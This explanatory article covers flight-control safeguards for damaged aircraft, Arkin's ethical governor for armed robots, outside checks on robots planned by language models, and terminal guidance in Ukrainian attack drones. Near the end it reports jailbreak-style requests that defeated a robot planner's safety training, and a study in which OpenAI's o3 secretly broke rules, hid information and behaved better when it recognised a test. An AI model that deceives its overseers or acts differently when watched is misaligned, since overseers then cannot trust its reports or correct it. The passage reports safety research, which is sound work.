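Guardrails predicted the F-16's path with a model of an intact jet. A hit can suddenly make such a model wrong, for example by jamming a control surface or removing part of a wing. Engineers have looked for ways to keep a damaged aircraft under control, and some of these methods have worked well in flight tests. But they also change how the aircraft responds, so a safeguard designed for the intact aircraft may let it fly into danger or block the manoeuvre that is keeping it in the air.

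### Spare channels and spare surfaces

In most modern jets, a computer sends electrical signals to actuators, the devices that move the control surfaces. A channel is one complete path from sensor to actuator. Spare channels protect against battle damage only if they are kept apart, because one fragment can cut every cable in a shared duct. If a hit on the fuselage has a one-in-ten chance of cutting any given duct, running two channels through separate ducts reduces the chance of losing both to between one in ten and one in 100, depending on how often a shell bursts close enough to spray both ducts with fragments.

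If a control surface jams or falls off, a second cable can't help, and the surviving surfaces have to take over its work. An F-15 fighter has two stabilators, tail surfaces that move together to pitch the nose up or down and in opposite directions to help the jet roll. If one jams, a pitch command produces half the expected effect and an unwanted roll. The computer can move the other stabilator twice as far and cancel the roll with the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings. But the working stabilator can produce only half the pair's maximum pitching effect before it reaches the end of its travel, and the ailerons have less travel left for turning.

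To share out the work this way, the computer needs to identify the broken surface. An adaptive controller doesn't need that information. It compares the aircraft's actual response with the intended one and adjusts its own settings to reduce the difference. The most important setting is usually the gain, which determines how strongly the controller reacts to an error.

### A model jet with part of its wing missing

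DARPA hired the avionics company Rockwell Collins to build software that could keep a damaged drone flying. The test aircraft was a small jet-powered model of the F/A-18 that took off, flew and landed without a pilot. Engineers deliberately ejected parts of it in flight. *Damage Tolerant Flight Control Systems for Unmanned Aircraft* (Gavrilets, 2008) describes a flight in April 2007 in which the model lost its right aileron, and two flights a year later in which it also lost 41% and then 60% of the right wing's "area moment".

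Area moment weights each piece of wing by its distance from the fuselage, so the tip counts most. On a plain rectangular wing, removing the outer 37% removes 60% of the area moment. Air & Space Forces Magazine, reporting on DARPA's announcement, said the aircraft lost most of its right wing, which is probably an exaggeration.

The faster of the software's two parts restored basic control within about a second. The shortened wing produced less lift than the other, and the remaining aileron was already at its limit countering the resulting roll. The software changed the jet's angle to the airflow so that air moving over its body and wings supplied some of the balancing force. David Vos, who ran the work at Rockwell Collins, compared this to reacting when a leg buckles on a porch step. "You catch yourself and worry about your knee later," he said in Popular Science's *When Drones Go Rogue In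 Friendly Skies* (2010).

The other part took about a minute to restore precise handling. It raised the gain by 40%, which reduced the typical error in the jet's roll angle from 4.1 to 2.4 degrees. The model then landed itself, less than a metre to the side of its planned path.

The engineers also briefly switched off the fast program during the flight with the greatest damage. The jet rolled to 90 degrees and lost height. This is the best evidence in the trials because it compares the same damaged aircraft with and without the program.

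*UAVs in damage tolerance flight tests from Rockwell Collins* (McHale, 2010) reports that in later tests the model landed after losing 60% of its right wing and 30% of both the right rudder and the right stabiliser, and again after losing about 80% of the wing. The software was then installed on the Shadow, a drone already in Army service. The Shadow stayed steady and landed after ejecting 20 inches of wing, according to sUAS News (2011).

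All these accounts come from the company and its sponsor, and a handful of successful landings cannot establish a survival rate. In the company's simulations with wind and turbulence, the model survived every time with 20% damage but only 90% of the time with 30% damage. A real hit might also do harm that ejecting a panel does not, such as starting a fire or destroying the computer that runs the recovery program.

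### NASA's adaptive F-15

NASA tried adaptive control on a piloted, full-size F-15. Engineers could simulate damage by moving the jet's canards, small extra wings near the nose, to make it less stable, as a change in its shape might. They could also lock one stabilator in place. Flights with the second-generation controller began in early 2006.

In this controller, a reference model calculated how a healthy jet should respond to the pilot's stick, and a conventional corrector reduced any remaining error. A neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called weights, detected patterns in the error and added commands to cancel them.

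The results depended on the kind of damage. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports that the network generally improved pitch control significantly when the canards made the jet less stable, but made precise formation flying harder when a stabilator was jammed. On a handling scale from 1 (best) to 10, pilots gave the damaged jet an average of 4 without the network and 5 with it, and one pilot's rating worsened from 4 to 7. There were few ratings, but the flight records also showed pilot-induced oscillations, in which a pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and make its swings larger.

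Burken and colleagues traced the trouble partly to the network's inputs. One input was the output of the conventional corrector, which rose and fell with the same error that drove the learning. A delay of about a twentieth of a second between the network and the flight computer caused small errors that learning could not remove. The weights kept growing in response, so the controller reacted more and more strongly, and the jet began to oscillate. The oscillation produced more error, which made the weights grow even faster.

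The engineers had anticipated unwanted learning and added an inhibit to keep the network from adapting when nothing was wrong. It blocked error signals below thresholds set at 120% of the largest error signals from a healthy jet. But some of these thresholds were unsuitable for a damaged jet. In one formation flight, the inhibit blocked most of the information reaching one part of the network's roll control, and that part did nearly all its adapting in the first few seconds after the failure.

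A revised network dropped the troublesome input, replaced the many separate thresholds with simpler ones, learned more slowly and let old weights fade. In flight, it handled stabilator failures significantly better than the earlier network or the controller with no network. It still ran on a processor with no duplicate, so one fault there could have disabled the adaptation.

### The X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew for research between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it could climb to more than 350,000 feet. Control surfaces have almost no air to push against at that height, and the air thickens quickly on the way down, so no single control gain suits the whole flight. One of the three X-15s therefore had an adaptive controller, the MH-96.

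The MH-96 raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation small. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), this gave the plane nearly the same response in almost all conditions and didn't require accurate advance knowledge of its aerodynamics. But stray signals could lower the gain at a bad moment, and the gain sometimes rose so high that the plane's motions grew instead of dying away. The controller also hid faults, as duplicated wiring does. Pilots generally didn't notice when electronic parts failed, because the spares and the changing gain compensated.

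On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew this X-15 with a new experiment in its right wing pod. The experiment's commercial motor had caused no trouble at lower altitudes, so engineers assumed it was safe higher up (NASA, 2015). In thin air, a high-voltage part began to arc, and the electrical disturbance spread to the plane's guidance and control systems.

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The arcing started one minute after launch and lasted nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and later the loss of automatic damping in pitch and roll, but the flight controller kept telling him he looked "real good". The plane drifted sideways to its direction of flight. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound.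 Adams reported a spin, and two seconds later the controller's next message was about the experiment and the camera.

After three turns, the plane came out of the spin in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth to their limits, as fast as they could move. The plane started to break up after another 17 seconds, and Adams died.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation caused the loads that destroyed the plane. The oscillation probably would not have happened if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. The controller did not start the accident, but it prevented a possible recovery. Engineers knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. They had relied on the pilot to disengage it, but Adams was in a failing aircraft with contradictory instruments. *A Comprehensive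 Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only loss of a crew in an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky are more optimistic about modern methods. They simulated the accident as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The MH-96 lost control of the simulated plane, but their own adaptive controller completed the flight. They claim that with it, all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely. The claim is too strong, because they assumed the 80% loss could represent the electrical fault, and their simulation did not reproduce the recovery from the spin. A controller that can handle a weak control surface might still fail when its sensors and power supply are unreliable.

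NASA later took a more cautious approach for its Space Launch System, a large rocket. A conventional controller with fixed gains does most of the steering. An adaptive part strengthens the controller's reactions when errors are large and weakens them when it detects unwanted oscillation. In 2013, NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 that flew more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories.

### An altitude floor under a damaged jet

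All these controllers keep a damaged aircraft flying by making it fly differently. A separate monitor can undo this if its limits were set for the undamaged aircraft. The model F/A-18 stayed in the air by flying at an unusual angle to the airflow, and a monitor that kept this angle within its normal range might have rolled the aircraft into the ground. Similarly, the 5 g pull that Auto GCAS uses to avoid the ground could break a damaged wing.

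The altitude floor in the F-16 example shows how a limit can also become too weak. With the floor at 1,000 metres and α at 0.5 per second, a jet at 1,040 metres has a margin *h* of 40 metres and may descend at up to 20 metres a second. Now suppose that damage makes the jet sink at an extra 30 metres a second, which the filter's model leaves out. If the pilot keeps descending as fast as the filter allows, the jet actually descends at 50 metres a second, and

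rate of change of *h* = −0.5*h* − 30

After *t* seconds, its height above the floor is

*h* = −60 + 100e^(−0.5*t*)

The jet crosses the floor after about one second and settles 60 metres below it. At that height, the filter commands a climb of 30 metres a second, which cancels the extra sink. A pilot who asked for level flight the whole time would cross the floor only a third of a second later and end at the same height. This might not matter over flat land at sea level, but the jet would hit a 950-metre ridge.

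### Wider margins

A designer can guard against this in advance by tightening the rule. If *d* is the extra sink that the designer allows for, the rule becomes

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h* + *d*

With *d* at 30, the damaged jet stays above the floor if it was at or above the floor when the damage occurred. But an undamaged jet then cannot descend below 1,060 metres, because *d*/α is 60. The table gives the altitude at which the jet settles if the pilot keeps trying to descend.

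| Extra sink the designer allowed for | Healthy jet | Jet with 30 m/s of extra sink | Jet with 45 m/s of extra sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 m | 940 m | 910 m |
| 15 m/s | 1,030 m | 970 m | 940 m |
| 30 m/s | 1,060 m | 1,000 m | 970 m |
| 45 m/s | 1,090 m | 1,030 m | 1,000 m |

A larger α would shrink the margin, but the jet would have to pull up harder and later. On every undamaged flight, the wider margin wrongly blocks the jet from flying at heights that would be safe. If the jet is hiding from radar behind hills, an extra 60 metres of height may expose it to the kind of missile that the margin was meant to help it survive.

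*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) finds the same trade-off in a more general form. Stronger protection makes a machine behave more cautiously, and this drawback is greatest when the real disturbance is much milder than the worst case. Protection against damage is especially prone to this problem because most flights have no damage and a few have a great deal. The paper suggests starting with a small margin and increasing it until the protection is adequate or the controls reach their limits.

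Wang, Xiao and Zhang (2025), in *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions*, claim that one of their filters needs no advance information about a disturbance, as long as the disturbance has some upper bound. It can also handle abrupt changes, which many earlier filters could not, and a hit is an abrupt change. They support this with a mathematical proof and simulations, but not flight tests.

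No margin helps for long if the damaged aircraft can't climb fast enough. Suppose the designer allowed for 30 metres a second of extra sink, and damage causes exactly that, but also limits the jet to a 20-metre-a-second climb before the sink is subtracted. Starting from 1,060 metres, the jet would cross the floor in about four seconds and keep falling at 10 metres a second, even with the filter commanding a climb.

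Engineers call such a problem infeasible. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) calculate in advance the region in which a filter can always find a command that satisfies both the safety limits and the limits of the controls. Designers could use this region to work out how much control power an aircraft can lose before the filter can no longer enforce its floor. The method assumes that the aircraft's motion follows linear equations, which is a good approximation near steady flight but a poor one for a jet tumbling after a hit.

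### Measuring the damaged aircraft

A monitor could instead keep estimating what the aircraft can still do. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş and van Wijk, 2026) proposes such a filter. Like Guardrails, it predicts the path the aircraft would follow under a backup controller. But it also re-estimates unknown quantities, including how strongly each control moves the aircraft, and calculates how wrong each estimate could be. It then tightens the safety limits to allow for that possible error.

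In the altitude example, this would let a healthy jet use nearly all the air above the floor, because the margin would widen only after damage. But the estimate has to arrive quickly. If the filter identifies the extra sink within half a second, the jet is still 18 metres above the floor and stays above it. If the filter takes two seconds, the jet is 23 metres below the floor by then. An early estimate is also likely to be rough. If the filter can only narrow the extra sink to between 10 and 50 metres a second, it has to allow for 50, which would hold the jet 40 metres above the floor until the estimate improves.

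*Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) combines re-estimation with an allowance for disturbances such as gusts. Its guarantee holds only if the machine starts inside a safe region that accounts for the estimation error. A jet that is hit when it is just above its minimum altitude might already be outside that region.

An adaptive controller alone does not always keep an aircraft within its safe limits. *Flight Envelope Protection for a Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Using Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (2026) studies an unpowered craft that glides at more than five times the speed of sound and must stay within 300 metres of its planned altitude. After a sudden upset, the craft went past this limit before an adaptive controller brought it back. Adding a safety filter kept it within the limit. The craft had enough control power in both cases, so the result may not apply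 to one that has lost part of its controls.

A filter can also be designed to bring an aircraft back after it crosses a limit. In *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a standard barrier filter could not keep an aircraft within its limits when there were disturbances or the model was wrong. With an extended version, the aircraft crossed the limit briefly before the filter steered it back. For a minimum altitude, this is useful if the designer sets the limit well above the ground, so the aircraft has room to recover.

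The filter may also bring back the kind of instability that destroyed the X-15. Engineers normally leave a margin so that a controller can react somewhat too strongly or too late without starting to oscillate. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) gives an example in which a filter kept an aircraft's pitch rate within its limits but removed this margin entirely whenever it was active. Damage can change both the strength and the timing of an aircraft's response, so the filter would be weakest after damage, when it is needed. The paper proposes basing the filter on the aircraft and its controller together instead of the aircraft alone.

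A monitor that re-estimates the aircraft's limits also loses some of the simplicity that made run-time assurance attractive. Reviewers have to check the estimator as well as the limits. False readings from a damaged sensor may cause the monitor to relax a limit that it should tighten.

### Giving up the weapon first

An armed aircraft can usually keep flying without working weapons. After damage, it could cut power to them but not to its flight controls, leaving more electricity and attention for getting home. Nuclear designers make a damaged warhead inoperable for safety, but here only the weapon would stop working, not the aircraft. The X-15 flight suggests that cutting this power could also remove a source of faults and distraction, since the experiment on board caused the electrical fault and distracted the people trying to manage it. NASA says that spacecraft designers now go to great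 lengths to isolate essential flight systems from other equipment, and the same precaution would suit a weapon's wiring.

Deciding when to disarm is the hard part. If an aircraft disarmed at every small fault, an enemy could stop it from firing by hitting it with a few fragments. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) offers a possible trigger, though it isn't about weapons. When a safety filter fails to produce a command, either the aircraft lacks the control power to stay within its limits or the software has failed to find an answer that exists. For filters with a single safety limit, the paper's method can determine which has happened. A designer could disarm the aircraft in the first case and switch to a backup calculation in the second. This would still miss damage that leaves the aircraft flying well but misaligns its gun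 or blinds its targeting camera, so the weapon would need its own checks.

An escort that disarms and flies home also leaves the aircraft it was protecting exposed. The altitude floor may have to be removed too, since a jet that can't descend below 1,000 metres can't land at an airfield near sea level. *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (2026) considers emergency landings with graded safety requirements, which would let designers relax less important limits first.

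In October 2026, HD Hyundai and Anduril claimed that their trial off California had demonstrated an uncrewed vessel capable of "damage response and weapons operations", according to The Vanguard USA. They say HD Hyundai's software detects damage to the vessel and starts corrective measures automatically. The reported scenarios included engine malfunctions, but neither this account nor the one in The Maritime Executive describes physical damage to the vessel or the firing of a weapon. It is therefore unclear from the companies' claims whether the software would keep the weapons available after a hit or shut them off.

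## Arkin's ethical governor: software that withholds permission to fire

Cutting power to a damaged aircraft's weapons stops every shot, including those its operators would have wanted. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to write software that would judge each shot separately. The US Army Research Office gave him $300,000 over three years, according to the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. In 2007 he published the design in a 117-page report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*. He called these first steps "very preliminary" in a passage that Schneier (2008) reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

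Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe the central part of the resulting prototype, the ethical governor, which is named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The robot's main controller decides where to go and what to attack. The governor sits between that controller and the weapons, and checks every command to use lethal force before it reaches them. It is an inhibit whose condition is a set of rules about war instead of a speed or an angle.

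### A shot must be required as well as allowed

The rules come from the laws of war, which limit whom and what soldiers may attack, and from rules of engagement, a commander's orders about when to use force. Arkin's team wrote them as prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking hospitals, and obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. The prohibitions in the laws of war stay in the robot's long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. The rules of engagement change with each mission.

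If no obligation applies, the governor withholds fire even when the shot would break no rule. Arkin chose this strict default partly to help establish responsibility, because someone must have written an order that called for the shot. The check runs as follows:

1. The robot must have authority to use lethal force, the mission must have a military need for it, and a person must have accepted responsibility.
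2. The robot's certainty about what the target is must exceed a threshold that people set before the mission. If it doesn't, the robot holds fire and may move to get a better look.
3. The governor checks every active prohibition, and a single breach stops the shot. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.
4. At least one obligation must apply.
5. The governor looks for a weapon and a release position that keep harm to bystanders within a limit. If it finds none, it withholds fire.

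When the governor blocks a command, it reports the broken rule to the operator and to the robot's planning software, which can propose something else.

The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It checks each position from which that weapon would work and rejects any that breaks a prohibition, for example because the blast would reach a hospital. It then estimates the casualties and damage from each remaining position and keeps the least harmful. The limit on harm to bystanders depends on the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. Level 1 permits no harm, level 2 low harm, levels 3 and 4 medium harm, and level 5 high harm. If the harm from the chosen position exceeds the limit, the governor tries the next weapon. The team made up all these values for the demonstration.

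### A funeral and a convoy

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, their own robot simulator. A simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs flew over an area with two "kill zones", where its orders allowed attacks. The targets were at level 2. The team set the main controller to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a kill zone. The team based this on a 2006 event in which American forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The controller orders an attack. The governor turns the sensor and map data into simple statements: the target is a group of soldiers, the drone has identified it, it is inside the kill zone, and it is near a cultural landmark. One prohibition forbids attacking any identified target near such a landmark, and the team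 had classed the cemetery as one. The governor blocks the attack without evaluating obligations or weapons, and the drone continues its patrol.

In another scenario, the drone finds a convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. Attacking the convoy breaks no prohibition, and an obligation to engage enemy convoys applies. The governor starts with a bomb, which has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy. It rejects release positions that would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and finds one that spares both but may kill people in the taxi. Level 2 permits low harm, so the governor allows the attack.

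The governor never checks whether a missile could have spared the taxi. It stops at the first weapon that meets the limit, so it minimises harm only for that weapon. Stopping there fits poorly with a principle the team wanted to follow, the philosopher Michael Walzer's "double intention", under which attackers must actively try to reduce civilian casualties. In the team's figures, a Hellfire endangers bystanders within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb, but has only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy. Four missiles would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) if their chances were independent. Starting with the missiles might save the people in the taxi but would let more convoys escape, so the order in which the program tries the weapons determines a serious moral choice.

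*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), Arkin's final report to the Army, lists only demonstrations in simulation. His team wrote both the rules and the scenarios, and did not measure how often the governor would allow a shot it should have blocked or block one it should have allowed. Nobody appears to have published results from a real weapon with such a governor.

### Taking weapons away after a bad result

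A companion program, the ethical adaptor, reacts to attacks that go wrong. After each attack, the robot compares the damage with the governor's estimate. If the damage was worse, the adaptor raises a number the team calls "guilt", though they stress that the robot feels nothing. The adaptor switches off each class of weapon when guilt passes that class's threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons. Guilt cannot fall during a mission. If it reaches its maximum, all weapons stay off until people have reviewed what happened, unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

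Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a later overview of the project, work through an example. A drone drops a bomb after predicting no harm to civilians, but the bomb kills two and badly damages a building. With a maximum of 100, the adaptor calculates

guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

Each civilian death adds 1, underestimating the casualties by one step adds 50, and underestimating the damage to buildings by one step adds 25. The factor of 0.75 is for a mission of medium importance. More important missions have a smaller factor, so the robot can do more harm before it loses its weapons. In the example, the drone loses its bombs, kills more civilians with a missile, and then loses all its weapons, but it can still do reconnaissance.

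The two deaths contributed only 1.5 points. If the governor had predicted and permitted them, the drone could have made at least 66 such attacks, killing 132 people, before the adaptor disarmed it. The team calls the weights arbitrary placeholders, but with these values the adaptor responds mostly to wrong predictions rather than to deaths. This is still useful because an estimator that has just been badly wrong may have worn or damaged sensors and be wrong again. But the adaptor depends on someone discovering the harm. In the example, soldiers on the ground found the two bodies. A drone operating alone might have missed the deaths and kept its bombs.

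### Who signs, and who can overrule

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a "responsibility advisor" for the operator. Before a mission, the operator logs in, reads and accepts each obligation separately, reviews any prohibitions that have changed since training, and types their name to accept responsibility.

This was partly a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime by a fully autonomous robot. Arkin and his co-authors think that people can be, if they have knowingly accepted the rules under which the robot will fire. A signature makes it harder for everyone to deny responsibility, but it is weaker grounds for blame if the robot misreads a scene in a way the operator could not have foreseen. The Army's reprimand of the Patriot officer in 2003 raised the same difficulty.

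The operator can also overrule the governor. To allow a blocked shot, two authorised people must send separate messages, neither from the robot itself. The operator must first read and acknowledge each rule the shot would break, and the system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. One person can stop a shot without explanation. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the override to fire, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

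They combine the governor's decision and the operator's override with a logical operation called exclusive-or, which makes the override reverse whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor | Operator's override | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds permission | Off | Cannot fire |
| Withholds permission | On | Can fire |
| Gives permission | Off | Can fire |
| Gives permission | On | Cannot fire |

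Under this arrangement, two refusals can combine into permission to fire. This would happen if an operator used the override to stop an attack and the governor then withdrew permission, for example because a bus had driven into the area. The two-person rule should prevent this, but only if the software records which kind of override the operator meant. A stop signal that could only remove permission would be safer.

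Both kinds of override also need a radio link. If the link fails, nobody can overrule the governor, but the governor can still permit attacks because it stores the obligations on board. A designer could make permission lapse when the link fails, but then an enemy could stop the robot from firing by jamming the link.

### A machine with nothing to fear

Arkin's main argument for such weapons is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians because they fear for their own lives, and may then plead self-defence. That defence doesn't apply to robots, so Arkin and colleagues argue that they should value civilian lives "above their own continued existence". If a car speeds towards a checkpoint and ignores a warning, a soldier has seconds to decide whether the driver is an attacker or just frightened. A robot alone at the checkpoint could hold its fire until the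 car stopped or hit it.

The argument is strong for a machine on its own but much weaker for one guarding people. If a robot protecting a barracks waits to fire, the soldiers inside bear the risk. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado feared for their own lives, but removing the crew would still have left people and equipment nearby to consider. Commanders may also want an expensive robot to defend itself, and Arkin's team admits no guarantee exists that designers will build robots to sacrifice themselves.

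Arkin also surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public. Of those who answered, 59% thought an autonomous robot should be able to refuse an order it found unethical, but 56% opposed letting one take human life in open warfare or covert operations. Sixty-nine percent thought robots would make wars easier to start, a risk that no check on individual shots can address. The typical respondent was a young Western man with a positive attitude to robots, so these figures do not represent public opinion.

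### False facts

The governor applies its rules to whatever the sensors report. The 2009 paper calls accurate identification of targets a "major assumption", and the later overview says it was still beyond the state of the art in most situations. Arkin replies that robots will eventually identify targets better than people, because they can combine data from more sensors and process it faster.

The certainty threshold helps only if the robot's certainty is accurate. Even then, five in every 100 targets that the robot identifies with 95% certainty are something else. If the robot is overconfident, the error rate is higher, and the governor cannot detect this. The main controller relies on the same sensors as the governor, so a false identification can cause errors in both. The same kind of common-cause failure made the Patriot crew's approval a weak check.

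Rules about places are less exposed to this problem, because the governor can compare the aim point with a map. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship with a human crew attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The American military's investigation found that the crew had taken off without the no-strike list, which gave the hospital's location, and had mistaken the hospital for a nearby building that the Taliban held. A governor would probably have blocked the attack if it had the list loaded, or if it withheld all permission to fire until someone loaded a current list. Maintenance would then include keeping the list up to date as well as testing switches.

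### Rules and judgement

Critics also object that the laws of war require judgement that rules cannot capture. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The governor applies a comparison that the author of its five-level table made in advance, using a level of importance that someone else assigned. At level 5, it permits high harm without checking whether that harm is excessive in the particular case.

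Arkin thinks the rules are clear enough for simple logic. He told Weng in an interview that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". He also points out that soldiers work under written rules of engagement, and that a robot acts only in support of a mission a commander has defined. People who write the rules in advance have more time to think than a soldier under fire, and others can review their work.

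This reply works better for some rules than for others. The prototype's hospital rule follows the Fourth Geneva Convention in forbidding attacks on civilian hospitals under any circumstances. But the convention also ends that protection if the hospital is used for acts harmful to the enemy and a warning is ignored. The prototype leaves out this exception, which makes the robot too cautious, but that is probably better than having software judge what counts as a harmful act.

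A missing prohibition causes the opposite mistake. Suppose nobody has written a rule about dams. If an enemy convoy parks on one, the obligation to attack convoys applies and no prohibition does, so the governor may permit a strike that floods a valley. The harm estimate could still prevent the strike, but only if it includes flooding. Requiring an obligation reduces the number of such gaps but doesn't eliminate them. Even without these gaps, a governor could not replace commanders and operators, because American policy requires them to exercise judgement over the use of force.

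### One altered line

A program that can recognise a harmful act contains knowledge that someone could use to cause harm. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed this with a laboratory robot that helped a person in a simple game. The robot predicted the results of its possible actions and chose the one that served the person's wishes. When the researchers changed one line of code, which rated how desirable an action was, the robot took the reward for itself and ignored the person's preferences.

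Winfield later argued in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) that putting ethical rules in a few lines of code makes those lines a single point of vulnerability. He accepted that any robot can be hacked but thought ethical robots were unusually vulnerable because the consequences could be so dangerous.

The experiment used a game, whereas an armed robot already has software that finds people and aims at them, even without a governor. How much danger a governor adds depends on what it can do. If it can only veto, an altered version can at worst allow an attack that the main controller has already ordered. Arkin's governor also chooses the weapon and the release position, so an altered version could make an attack worse. It would be safer if the planner made these choices and the governor could only reject them. Designers could also keep the rules on separate hardware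 that the robot's other software cannot change. The two-key protection for the laws of war is a step toward this.

### Outside checks and trained restraint

Arkin kept most machine learning out of the governor and its companion components. He allowed the adaptor to change the rules only between missions, and operators had to be able to inspect the changes. Many newer robots plan with a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and can turn a spoken request into a list of actions. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, which puts the restraint inside the planner, as adjustments to billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules.

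*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tests RoboGuard, an outside check on planners of this kind. A separate language model turns general safety rules into precise conditions for the robot's surroundings, and a logic program then changes any plan that would break them. When given requests designed to defeat the planner's training, the robot carried out 92% of the unsafe plans without RoboGuard and less than 2.5% with it. RoboGuard did not worsen the robot's performance on safe plans. Because a language model writes the conditions, the logic program could miss a mistake in them.

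Wang, Poskitt and Sun's *AgentSpec* (2025) checks each action against rules written in a simple programming language, which takes only milliseconds. How well it worked depended heavily on who wrote the rules. Rules written by people stopped every hazardous action in tests on simulated household robots, but those a language model wrote for such robots caught only about 71% of the risky actions.

Training can also have a large effect. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written set of principles before acting. The share of tests in which it secretly broke rules or hid information fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and behaved better in those cases, so the improvement in ordinary use may be smaller.

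These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differed and only the RoboGuard figures come from deliberate attacks on the planner. None of the studies involved weapons, but they suggest different uses for the two methods. An outside check suits precise rules, such as a ban on firing into a marked area, and it keeps working when developers replace the planner. It does little about dangers that nobody has listed. Training may cover some unlisted dangers, but testers have to infer from the model's behaviour what it has learned, and repeat this after each retraining.

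A designer can use both a trained planner and an outside check, but both could still fail if a camera misidentifies an ambulance as an army lorry.

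## Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack without a radio link

Ukrainian forces use attack drones that continue to their targets after losing the radio link. A boat that loses its link can idle, and a reconnaissance aircraft can fly home, but an attack fails if the drone stops or turns back seconds from its target. If attack drones were built to do that, an enemy could defeat every attack by jamming the link.

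### How jamming stops an attack

Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The drone carries an explosive charge and usually destroys itself in the attack. The pilot needs two radio signals, one carrying video from the drone and one carrying commands to it. A jammer blocks these signals by transmitting a stronger one on the same frequencies.

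*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It describes small Russian jammers that protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around something valuable, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. The small jammers cut the radio link as the drone nears its target, when the pilot most needs to steer. Hills and buildings can also cut it as a drone descends behind them, and Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones. Even a working link may have a delay of two to three seconds, which makes a moving vehicle hard to hit.

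The Hornet, an attack drone that connects through Starlink satellites, can lose its link in a sharp turn or steep dive because its antenna no longer points at the satellites, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*.

Terminal guidance removes the need for a link at the end of the flight. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and marks it. Software then follows the marked object in the camera's picture and steers the drone towards it. The pilot can make small corrections while the link still works, and the drone continues if the link fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that this function covers the last seconds of flight, when pilots frequently lose the signal.

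### What the hit rates are worth

CSIS reports that drones succeed about 10 to 20% of the time without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% of the time with it. These are the best public figures, but they come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers, not from a trial. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on the figures, which makes them somewhat more credible. However, companies that sell guidance benefit from a high figure, and people in one small industry may all be repeating the same estimate.

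The study reports that guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, but a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% could be an increase of 3.5 to 8 times. It also gives a success rate of 30–50% for highly skilled pilots, and compared with them, guidance would make success only 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making an average pilot as good as an expert, which matters to an army that has to train pilots quickly.

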